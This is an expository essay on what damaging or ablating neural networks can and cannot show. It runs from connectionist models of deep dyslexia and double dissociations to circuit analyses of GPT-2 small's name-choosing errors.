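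Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. One patient read "night" as "sleep", an error of meaning, and "scandal" as "sandals", a visual error. Patients who make errors of meaning nearly always also make visual errors. One explanation was that these patients have several separate faults, which occur together only because of how the brain is laid out.

In *Lesioning an 'attractor' network* (1991), Hinton and Shallice tested whether a single fault could produce both kinds of error. Their network turned the spellings of 40 short words into meanings. Plaut and Shallice describe its design in *Deep dyslexia* (1993). It had 28 units for letters, 68 for features of meaning such as "has legs" or "found on farms", and 40 units between them. Another 60 "clean-up" units received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back. The direct pathway from the letters produced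 a rough meaning, and over several steps the clean-up loop moved it towards the nearest meaning the network had learned.

Hinton and Shallice removed random units or connections, or added noise to the weights, in one part of the network at a time. They counted an answer only if the resulting pattern was close to one word's meaning and clearly further from every other word's. If the word was "cat", they classed "dog" as a semantic error, "cot" as a visual error, "rat" as both and "mug" as neither.

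Damage almost anywhere produced errors of meaning, visual errors and mixed errors more often than random answers would. Even damage confined to the clean-up loop, which has no connection to the letter units, caused visual errors. The direct pathway tends to give words with similar spellings similar rough meanings, and a damaged loop can fail to separate them. Someone who assumed that each kind of error came from a different damaged part would therefore have inferred at least two damaged parts when there was only one.

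The same problem arises when researchers ablate part of a transformer, because the later layers go on processing the altered signal.

The proportions of the errors were more informative. Damage near the letters caused relatively more visual errors, and damage near the meaning units caused relatively more errors of meaning. In Plaut and Shallice's follow-up networks, the ratio between the two varied by a factor of 3 to 10 depending on the location of the damage. But the proportions also depend on how researchers classify errors. Hinton and Shallice called two words visually similar if they shared even one letter. This was true of 36% of all pairs, while only 18% had related meanings, so visual errors always seemed more common. When Plaut and Shallice made the two kinds about equally likely by chance, damage near the meaning units caused one network to make 20% more errors of meaning than errors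 with a visual component, and damage near the letters caused it to make 30% fewer.

Mixed errors, in which the wrong word resembles the right one in both appearance and meaning, gave a clue to the network's layout. Some are bound to occur by chance, because some words that look alike happen to have related meanings. Hinton and Shallice's network made more than chance would explain after nearly every kind of damage. When Plaut and Shallice trained networks with other layouts on noisy input, they found this excess only where the intermediate units took part in the clean-up process. They concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which effects are general. An observer could use the excess to tell designs apart, but only after building and damaging a network of each candidate design.

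Hinton and Shallice also found an effect that disappeared when they trained the network again from different random weights and damaged it in the same way. When they cut connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units in the first network, it still got 75% of food words right, compared with 34% for the next best category. That result alone would have strongly suggested that the network had a specialised part for storing food words. A surprising result from ablating one trained network therefore needs checking on others.

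### Two lesions with opposite effects

Neuropsychologists have a more careful argument for separate parts. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) explains it with the example of an injured knee. Someone with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it. So if an injury spares one ability and harms another, the harmed ability may just be harder.

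A second patient with the opposite problem seems to rule out the explanation that one ability is simply harder than the other. Neuropsychologists call this pair of cases a *double dissociation* and have often treated it as the best evidence for *modules*, or separate parts dedicated to separate functions. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives an example from reading. Patient PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while patient CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones.

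Plaut and Shallice produced both patterns in one network. They trained it on 20 concrete words, such as "tart", and 20 abstract words, such as "tact", and gave the concrete words more features of meaning. The table shows how many words the network still read correctly, averaged over 50 random lesions of each kind.

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 53% | 25% |
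| 20% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 79% | 79% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

Concrete words have many features, so they activate the clean-up units strongly, and the loop through those units can often repair a poor signal from the direct pathway. Abstract words get less help from the loop and depend more on the direct pathway. Damage to the direct pathway therefore causes more errors on abstract words, while severe damage to the loop causes more errors on concrete words.

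The whole network processes both concrete and abstract words, but *Commentary on Thomas* points out that the standard reasoning would lead us to conclude that it had a separate module for each. The inference fails because it depends on the assumption that a system's parts divide up the work in the same way as the investigator's test. Here the investigator sorted the words into concrete and abstract, but some parts of the network produced a rough meaning and others repaired it.

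Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied this network further and found that lesions of equal size had varied effects, which made conclusions from single patients risky. Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network with no intermediate or clean-up units. Its letter units were connected to meaning units, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each to simulate 100 patients, and randomly removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections from every copy.

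After damage to the connections from letters to meaning, most of these "patients" did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete words at every level of damage. Two patients with the same type of lesion could therefore form a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* similarly argues that such pairs can come from the two ends of one bell curve. However, Malharin and colleagues measured how far each output was from the correct meaning, not whether the network chose the wrong word. They also counted small differences between the two word types, so some of their reversals might not be large enough to convince a neuropsychologist.

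When the connections among the meaning units were damaged instead, nearly every simulated patient did worse on concrete words. An investigator who averaged over many lesions could therefore have learned that the two sets of connections have different functions, but not what those functions are.

Bullinaria argues that many double dissociations in networks occur only because the networks are too small. In a network with 30 hidden units, a single connection's contribution to an output was often larger than the sum of all the contributions, because other connections cancelled part of it, so cutting that connection could change an answer drastically. Such large contributions were rare in a network with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria found that avoiding the problem can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task needs.

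Plaut's network had only ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer, but Bullinaria does not dismiss its double dissociation as a result of its small size. Two parts that do different work should produce one, and Bullinaria thinks the only disagreement is whether to call them modules. That is a fair reading, but it gives an investigator little help in finding out what each part does. Chater, a cognitive scientist who worked with Bullinaria, argues that double dissociations are not a reliable way to discover the structure of the mind in general, but that a particular deficit can still be a problem for a particular model. For example, some patients can still read familiar words but not made-up ones, a pattern that is hard to reproduce in some network models of reading.

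### The inputs that any damage would break

Bullinaria also showed that a damaged network's errors can depend mostly on how it was trained. One network was trained on 200 items that followed a regular pattern and 20 that did not, with half of each group presented 20 times as often as the other half. It learned the frequent and regular items first, and by the end of training these had the largest margins, meaning their outputs were furthest from the threshold for an error.

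Bullinaria then removed connections, removed hidden units or shrank all the weights. In every case, items with the smallest margins tended to fail first, so the network lost items in roughly the reverse of the order it had learned them.

Training frequency explains a result that had seemed to contradict Bullinaria's work. In 1993, Marchman trained a network on English past tenses and found that damage harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones. But Marchman had shown the network irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria's network likewise lost rare regular items before frequent irregular ones. An observer who didn't know the training frequencies might have inferred that Marchman's network handled irregular verbs in a separate, sturdier part.

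Anyone who ablates part of a network should check which inputs fail after any damage of similar size. In a network that adds, for example, sums with long runs of 9s are rare in random training data, so they may fail first whichever component is removed. Removing random components, or shrinking all the weights slightly, would give a list of inputs to compare with. Failures are good evidence about what the chosen component does only if they are more common after removing it than after this other damage.

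### A transistor for Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it completely. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

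Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because it might suggest that the chip has some transistors for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders, when the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding bits, that are not specific to any game.

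A transistor could be necessary for only one of the three games if, for example, it helped carry out an instruction that the other two never used. If that game were Pitfall, the transistor would look specific to Pitfall until someone tested a fourth game that used the same instruction. Whether a transistor is labeled specific to one game therefore depends as much on which games the investigator tests as on what the transistor does.

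The 1,565 transistors whose removal made no difference are also hard to interpret. Some may do work that none of the three games needs. In other systems, a second part can do the missing part's work. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues report that damage to one side of the brain often has little effect, while the same total amount of damage spread across both sides can be catastrophic. They found the same difference in artificial networks, including simple ones. A network may therefore still use a component whose ablation causes no errors, and ablating components in pairs may reveal this.

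*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had made a similar point in 2014 with a parable. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers hit with hammers, finds that those with faulty video share damage to the video card, and concludes that the card is necessary for video. The conclusion is correct, but it does not explain how the computer works. Jonas and Kording likewise accept that removing a whole graphics chip might show roughly where a function is, but they do not count this as understanding.

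Jonas and Kording's microprocessor experiment was too limited to show that deliberate damage is useless, because they recorded only whether a game started and so had no wrong scores or garbled pictures to study. They also suggest that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. The modular-addition networks do repeat a single operation, and circle isolation was informative because researchers already had a formula that predicted which sums would fail. Language models are more like the chip. Their components can serve many tasks, which makes it harder to learn what a component does from the errors that follow its ablation.

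### Errors that fit a rule the network doesn't contain

After an ablation, a network's errors sometimes fit a simple rule, but the remaining parts may not follow that rule. Psychologists have argued for decades about a similar question, whether children whose errors fit a rule are actually following it.

In 1976, Robert Siegler studied how children predict the movement of a balance scale with weights on pegs at different distances from the centre. Siegler chose problems on which different rules would give different answers, and then assigned children to one of four rules:

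- Rule I: compare only the number of weights.
- Rule II: compare the weights, and compare the distances only if the weights are equal.
- Rule III: always consider both, but guess or muddle through if they point in opposite directions.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results, which is correct.

For example, if there are three weights on the second peg on the left and three on the fourth peg on the right, a child using Rule I says the scale will balance. A child using any of the other rules says the right side will fall.

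In 1989, James McClelland trained a network on the balance scale task. The network had no explicit rules, only connection weights that changed slightly with each round of training, yet it went through periods in which its answers fit Siegler's rules. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) compared an extended version of the network with data from 314 children. In one test of nine problems, both sides of the scale always held the same number of weights, while the difference in their distances from the center grew and then shrank. A child who strictly followed Rule I would get every problem wrong, and one who strictly followed Rule II would get every problem right.

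Eleven children (3.5%) answered correctly only when the difference was large, and they started and stopped doing so at the same size of difference. Another 26 (8.3%) started answering correctly partway through and continued to the end. The network showed the first pattern in 5.5% of its test sessions and the second in 5.2%. Schapiro and McClelland conclude that most children become gradually more sensitive to distance instead of suddenly adopting a new rule, though they acknowledge that a few children made larger jumps than the network usually did. They also describe a rival model that uses distance only when the difference is noticeable enough. It can produce the same patterns, so we can't tell from these errors which model is right.

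Critics have also questioned whether such networks match children at all. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) objected that Siegler's criterion for assigning children to rules was arbitrary and proposed latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by their patterns of answers and tests how many groups the data require. In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007) applied this method to a type of network that, unlike McClelland's, adds units as it learns. *Modeling Cognitive Development on Balance Scale Phenomena* had already applied this type to the task. Quinlan and colleagues found that the networks never mastered Rule IV and sometimes acquired rules that nobody had seen in people.

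In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) replied that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable groups, so the strange rules might not be real. They also expected simple extensions to let the networks master Rule IV. In *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen answered that the method's problems were less severe than Shultz and Takane claimed, and that Siegler's scoring resembled a very restricted version of latent class analysis. Schapiro and McClelland found that the groups identified in the children's data could change with the assumptions of the analysis.

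The failure to master Rule IV is the more serious criticism, because it doesn't depend on small groups. It is also easy to miss, because a network that added weight and distance instead of multiplying them would still get many problems right. With one weight on the fifth peg and three on the second peg of the other side, it would choose the wrong side, because the sums are 6 and 5 but the products are 5 and 6. McClelland's network can also give answers that fit the addition rule without adding anything. Schapiro and McClelland note that people who really added would show it in their reaction times, which the network would not reproduce.

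None of this justifies inferring rules from rule-like errors, but it does suggest testing ablated networks by varying the size of the feature they seem to ignore. For example, if a bracket-matching network starts to accept misordered strings after an ablation, testing it on strings with larger violations could show whether it has lost its order check or only become less sensitive to misordering.

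## Whether a known circuit reproduces the network's errors

Researchers also check a circuit by ablating, or removing, everything outside it. If the circuit fully explains the network's behaviour, the circuit alone should make the same mistakes as the full network. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues tested this on several circuits, most thoroughly on one in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model.

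### Choosing between two names

That circuit performs *indirect object identification*, which means choosing which of two names completes a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, because John is the giver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

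They describe its algorithm as finding all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discarding any name that appears more than once, and outputting the one that remains. They traced these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before. The *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject, the giver) pass this information to the *name movers*, which copy a name into the answer, so that the name movers attend to Mary instead of John.

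To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contained three different names. The circuit kept 87% of the average difference between the two names' logits. That average provides little evidence about mistakes, because the model makes so few of them.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 new prompts of this kind, and it preferred the wrong name in 884. They then measured how often the published circuit and three circuits found by automated search methods each made the same choice as the model, separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. The table shows the results when averages replace everything outside the circuit. Its last two rows are for a second task, described below.

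| Task and circuit | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names, published circuit | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Names, ACDC search | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Names, EAP-IG search | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Names, Edge Pruning search | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| Docstrings, published circuit | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstrings, EAP-IG search | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Because there are only two names to choose from, a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. The published circuit was therefore right on about 99.4% of prompts, slightly more often than the full model (99.1%).

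A single agreement rate for all prompts would hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published circuit gave the model's answer, mistakes included, 99% of the time. But at the error rate above, the model would get only about one of the 100 test prompts wrong, so a circuit that reproduced none of its mistakes could still score 99%.

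In the docstring task, a four-layer network completes a Python function's documentation by naming the next argument. It chooses from 14 words and gets about 35% of prompts wrong. The EAP-IG circuit gave the same wrong word in 69.4% of these cases, so circuits don't always reproduce errors poorly. But it matched the network slightly less often when the network was right, so it is only a rough copy in both cases.

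### Controls for simpler explanations

The gap can appear even when the data used to search for a circuit include many errors, so a shortage of errors may not explain it. The language model Gemma-2 wrongly answered 38% of the multiple-choice science questions used in one search. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections preserved 80.3% of its correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

The errors might also be near misses, which any small disturbance could reverse. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer for which the model's top two logits were about equally far apart. Near misses explained some of the gaps in agreement between correct answers and errors. For a circuit in Llama-3.1, agreement was 80.0% on all correct science answers but 46.7% on the matched ones, below the 54.9% on errors. Near misses explained almost none of the gap for the published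 name circuit, which still agreed with the model on 94.9% of matched correct answers and 14.8% of errors.

The researchers also tried giving errors more weight during the search. When errors made up half of the weight, ACDC's circuits reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Because correct answers are much more common than errors, the circuits stopped matching roughly 30 correct answers for each additional error they reproduced.

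The result also depends on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with their activity on a different sentence instead of an average, the published name circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors. It also began to fail on 8.8% of the prompts the model gets right, making about 24 new mistakes for each error it reproduced.

Ablation can make a worse circuit look better, according to Geng and colleagues, partly because the remaining parts receive unusual inputs. In a task where the model completes a range of years and should pick an end year later than the start, they compared pairs of equally large circuits using a standard score of how closely each circuit's output matched the model's. When the ablated parts' activity was replaced with activity from other prompts, the score favoured the circuit that gave fewer valid end years in 4.4% of pairs. When it was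 replaced with zeros, the score did so in 53.4%. If a circuit fails to reproduce an error, it may therefore lack a part, or the ablation may have disturbed the parts it has.

### Adding the missing heads

To test whether missing parts were the cause, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add to the published name circuit. They could add each head at particular places in the sentence, such as the last word, which gave 3,574 possible additions. The search rewarded reproducing the model's errors and penalised losing its correct answers, and it selected 63 additions.

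They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of these errors, compared with 14.2% for the published circuit. Agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. It matched 137 more of the model's errors than the published circuit did, and 106 fewer of its correct answers. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half point the researchers had intended to allow.

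Adding almost any heads to a circuit brings it closer to the whole model, so some improvement was to be expected. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Another control left the published circuit unchanged and raised the logit of the repeated name by a fixed amount. At the same agreement on correct answers, this reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The chosen heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

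### An error that begins with a bone

One of the recovered errors is on the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, but the model prefers Courtney. The published circuit chooses Sara.

Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to the object, "bone". Some of the added heads pick up information from that word, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read from the second "Courtney". The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy that name.

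They tested this route on all 137 recovered errors. First they inserted only the changed signal from the S-inhibition heads into the published circuit, which then chose the wrong name on 120 prompts. Next they gave the added heads the information those heads would have picked up if the object had been "snack", which restored the right name on 107 prompts. When they repeated that test with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared, so most but not all of the object's effect passes through those heads. They don't know which property of the object matters.

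In a second route to error, five heads in the first layer change how the model represents the correct name, making it harder to retrieve. Copying that change into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the errors.

### Systematic errors that reveal little about the algorithm

The three-step algorithm makes no use of the object, so errors that depend on it come from outside the algorithm. Such errors can still be very regular. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts with eight different objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. In five such sets of prompts, the failure rate for keys was always between 75% and 93%. (They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, including words such as "the", so their overall accuracy of 79.7% is not comparable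 with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%.)

Anyone could find this pattern by sorting the model's answers by object and use it to predict failures very well, but it would not lead them to the rule about repeated names. When the model picks the wrong one of the two names, it always picks the repeated one, so an observer who relied on these errors might conclude that the model tends to copy repeated names, when its algorithm avoids them.

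The model's failures on the keys prompts turned out not to come from confusing two meanings of "key", although the pattern suggests this. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features, and found a feature that was about 56 times more active on failures than on successes. Its automatically generated label was "cryptographic keys". But when they removed the feature, accuracy on the keys prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of rising. In the four other sets of prompts, a different feature had the strongest link to failure.

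Parts outside the circuit can also help the model get the right answer. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) looked for prompts on which the published circuit's output differed most from the model's. Many of these prompts mentioned a kiss, a necklace or a basketball. The model answered them correctly, but the circuit often preferred the word "them" to either name. The researchers suspect that some parts outside the circuit activate only when the object is romantic, but they did not identify those parts.

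The bracket-closing errors that Rai and colleagues studied also come from components that override a sound method. All seven of their models closed one or two brackets perfectly, but most did badly with three or four. Yet one attention head in CodeLlama-7b chose the right number of brackets almost every time at all four lengths, which was better than the whole model's average of 96%. An observer who saw only the models' errors would probably miss this and infer that the models cannot count that far.

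### Telling the two sources of error apart

Other errors follow from the algorithm. Its second step discards every name that appears more than once, so it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives something away. The model then wrongly preferred John on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. These prompts break a step of the algorithm, as carry cascades do in the one-layer adder.

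Even here the algorithm predicts the errors only roughly. Taken literally, the algorithm leaves no name to output on these prompts, but the model still preferred the correct name on 77% of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why, and that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

An investigator with a proposed algorithm can separate errors the algorithm causes from errors with other sources by changing one thing in the input at a time. The algorithm is a likely source if errors rise when the investigator changes something it uses, such as how often a name appears, while the source is probably elsewhere if they rise when the investigator changes something it ignores, such as the object. An observer who has only the errors can't do this, because they don't know what the algorithm uses. They might see more errors when the object is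 keys and wrongly conclude that the algorithm uses the object.

The investigator can also run the circuit alone. Errors that the algorithm causes should remain, and errors from outside it should disappear. By this test, about 85% of GPT-2 small's errors on the name task come from outside the published circuit. They may still come from the algorithm, because the researchers may have missed some of the heads that carry it out. Putting back one outside signal at a time, as with "bone" and "snack", gives better evidence.

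The Courtney error also shows that the two sources can combine. The disturbance starts with the object but takes effect through the heads that carry out the algorithm's second step. The algorithm can explain how the model came to output the repeated name, but not why a bone would have this effect.

### What reproducing an error proves

Zhang and colleagues regard reproducing a model's exact errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit meant to explain the model's behaviour. In one of their experiments, they took a circuit from the model Qwen-2.5 and added a fixed amount to the score of each answer option on the science questions. This raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 38.5% to 62.8%, and its agreement on correct answers from 59.3% to 70.3%, without identifying any computation inside the model. According to *How far can observation take us*,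 comparing inputs and outputs is not enough to choose among candidate circuits, even on inputs far beyond the training data.

Whether a circuit must reproduce the network's errors depends on what the researchers claim. A circuit that misses the Courtney error can't be a full account of how GPT-2 small completes these sentences, but it could still correctly describe how the model usually finds the right name, which is what Wang and colleagues set out to explain.

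These results also come from language models, whose circuits researchers understand less completely than those of the small networks in earlier sections. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied three strict tests to six circuits: whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it leaves nothing useful for the task, and whether every connection in it is needed. Two circuits built with the Tracr compiler passed all three tests. The name circuit passed none, and the docstring circuit passed only the last.

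A network trained on a single task also has less outside the circuit to interfere. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) reports that a one-layer network with two attention heads, trained only to choose between names, did so perfectly. Any errors it did make could hardly come from a part that handles objects such as bones or keys. But even in reverse-engineered networks, errors can come from outside the algorithm. During grokking, the modular-addition networks already had much of their general algorithm, but the memorised solution was still causing errors.
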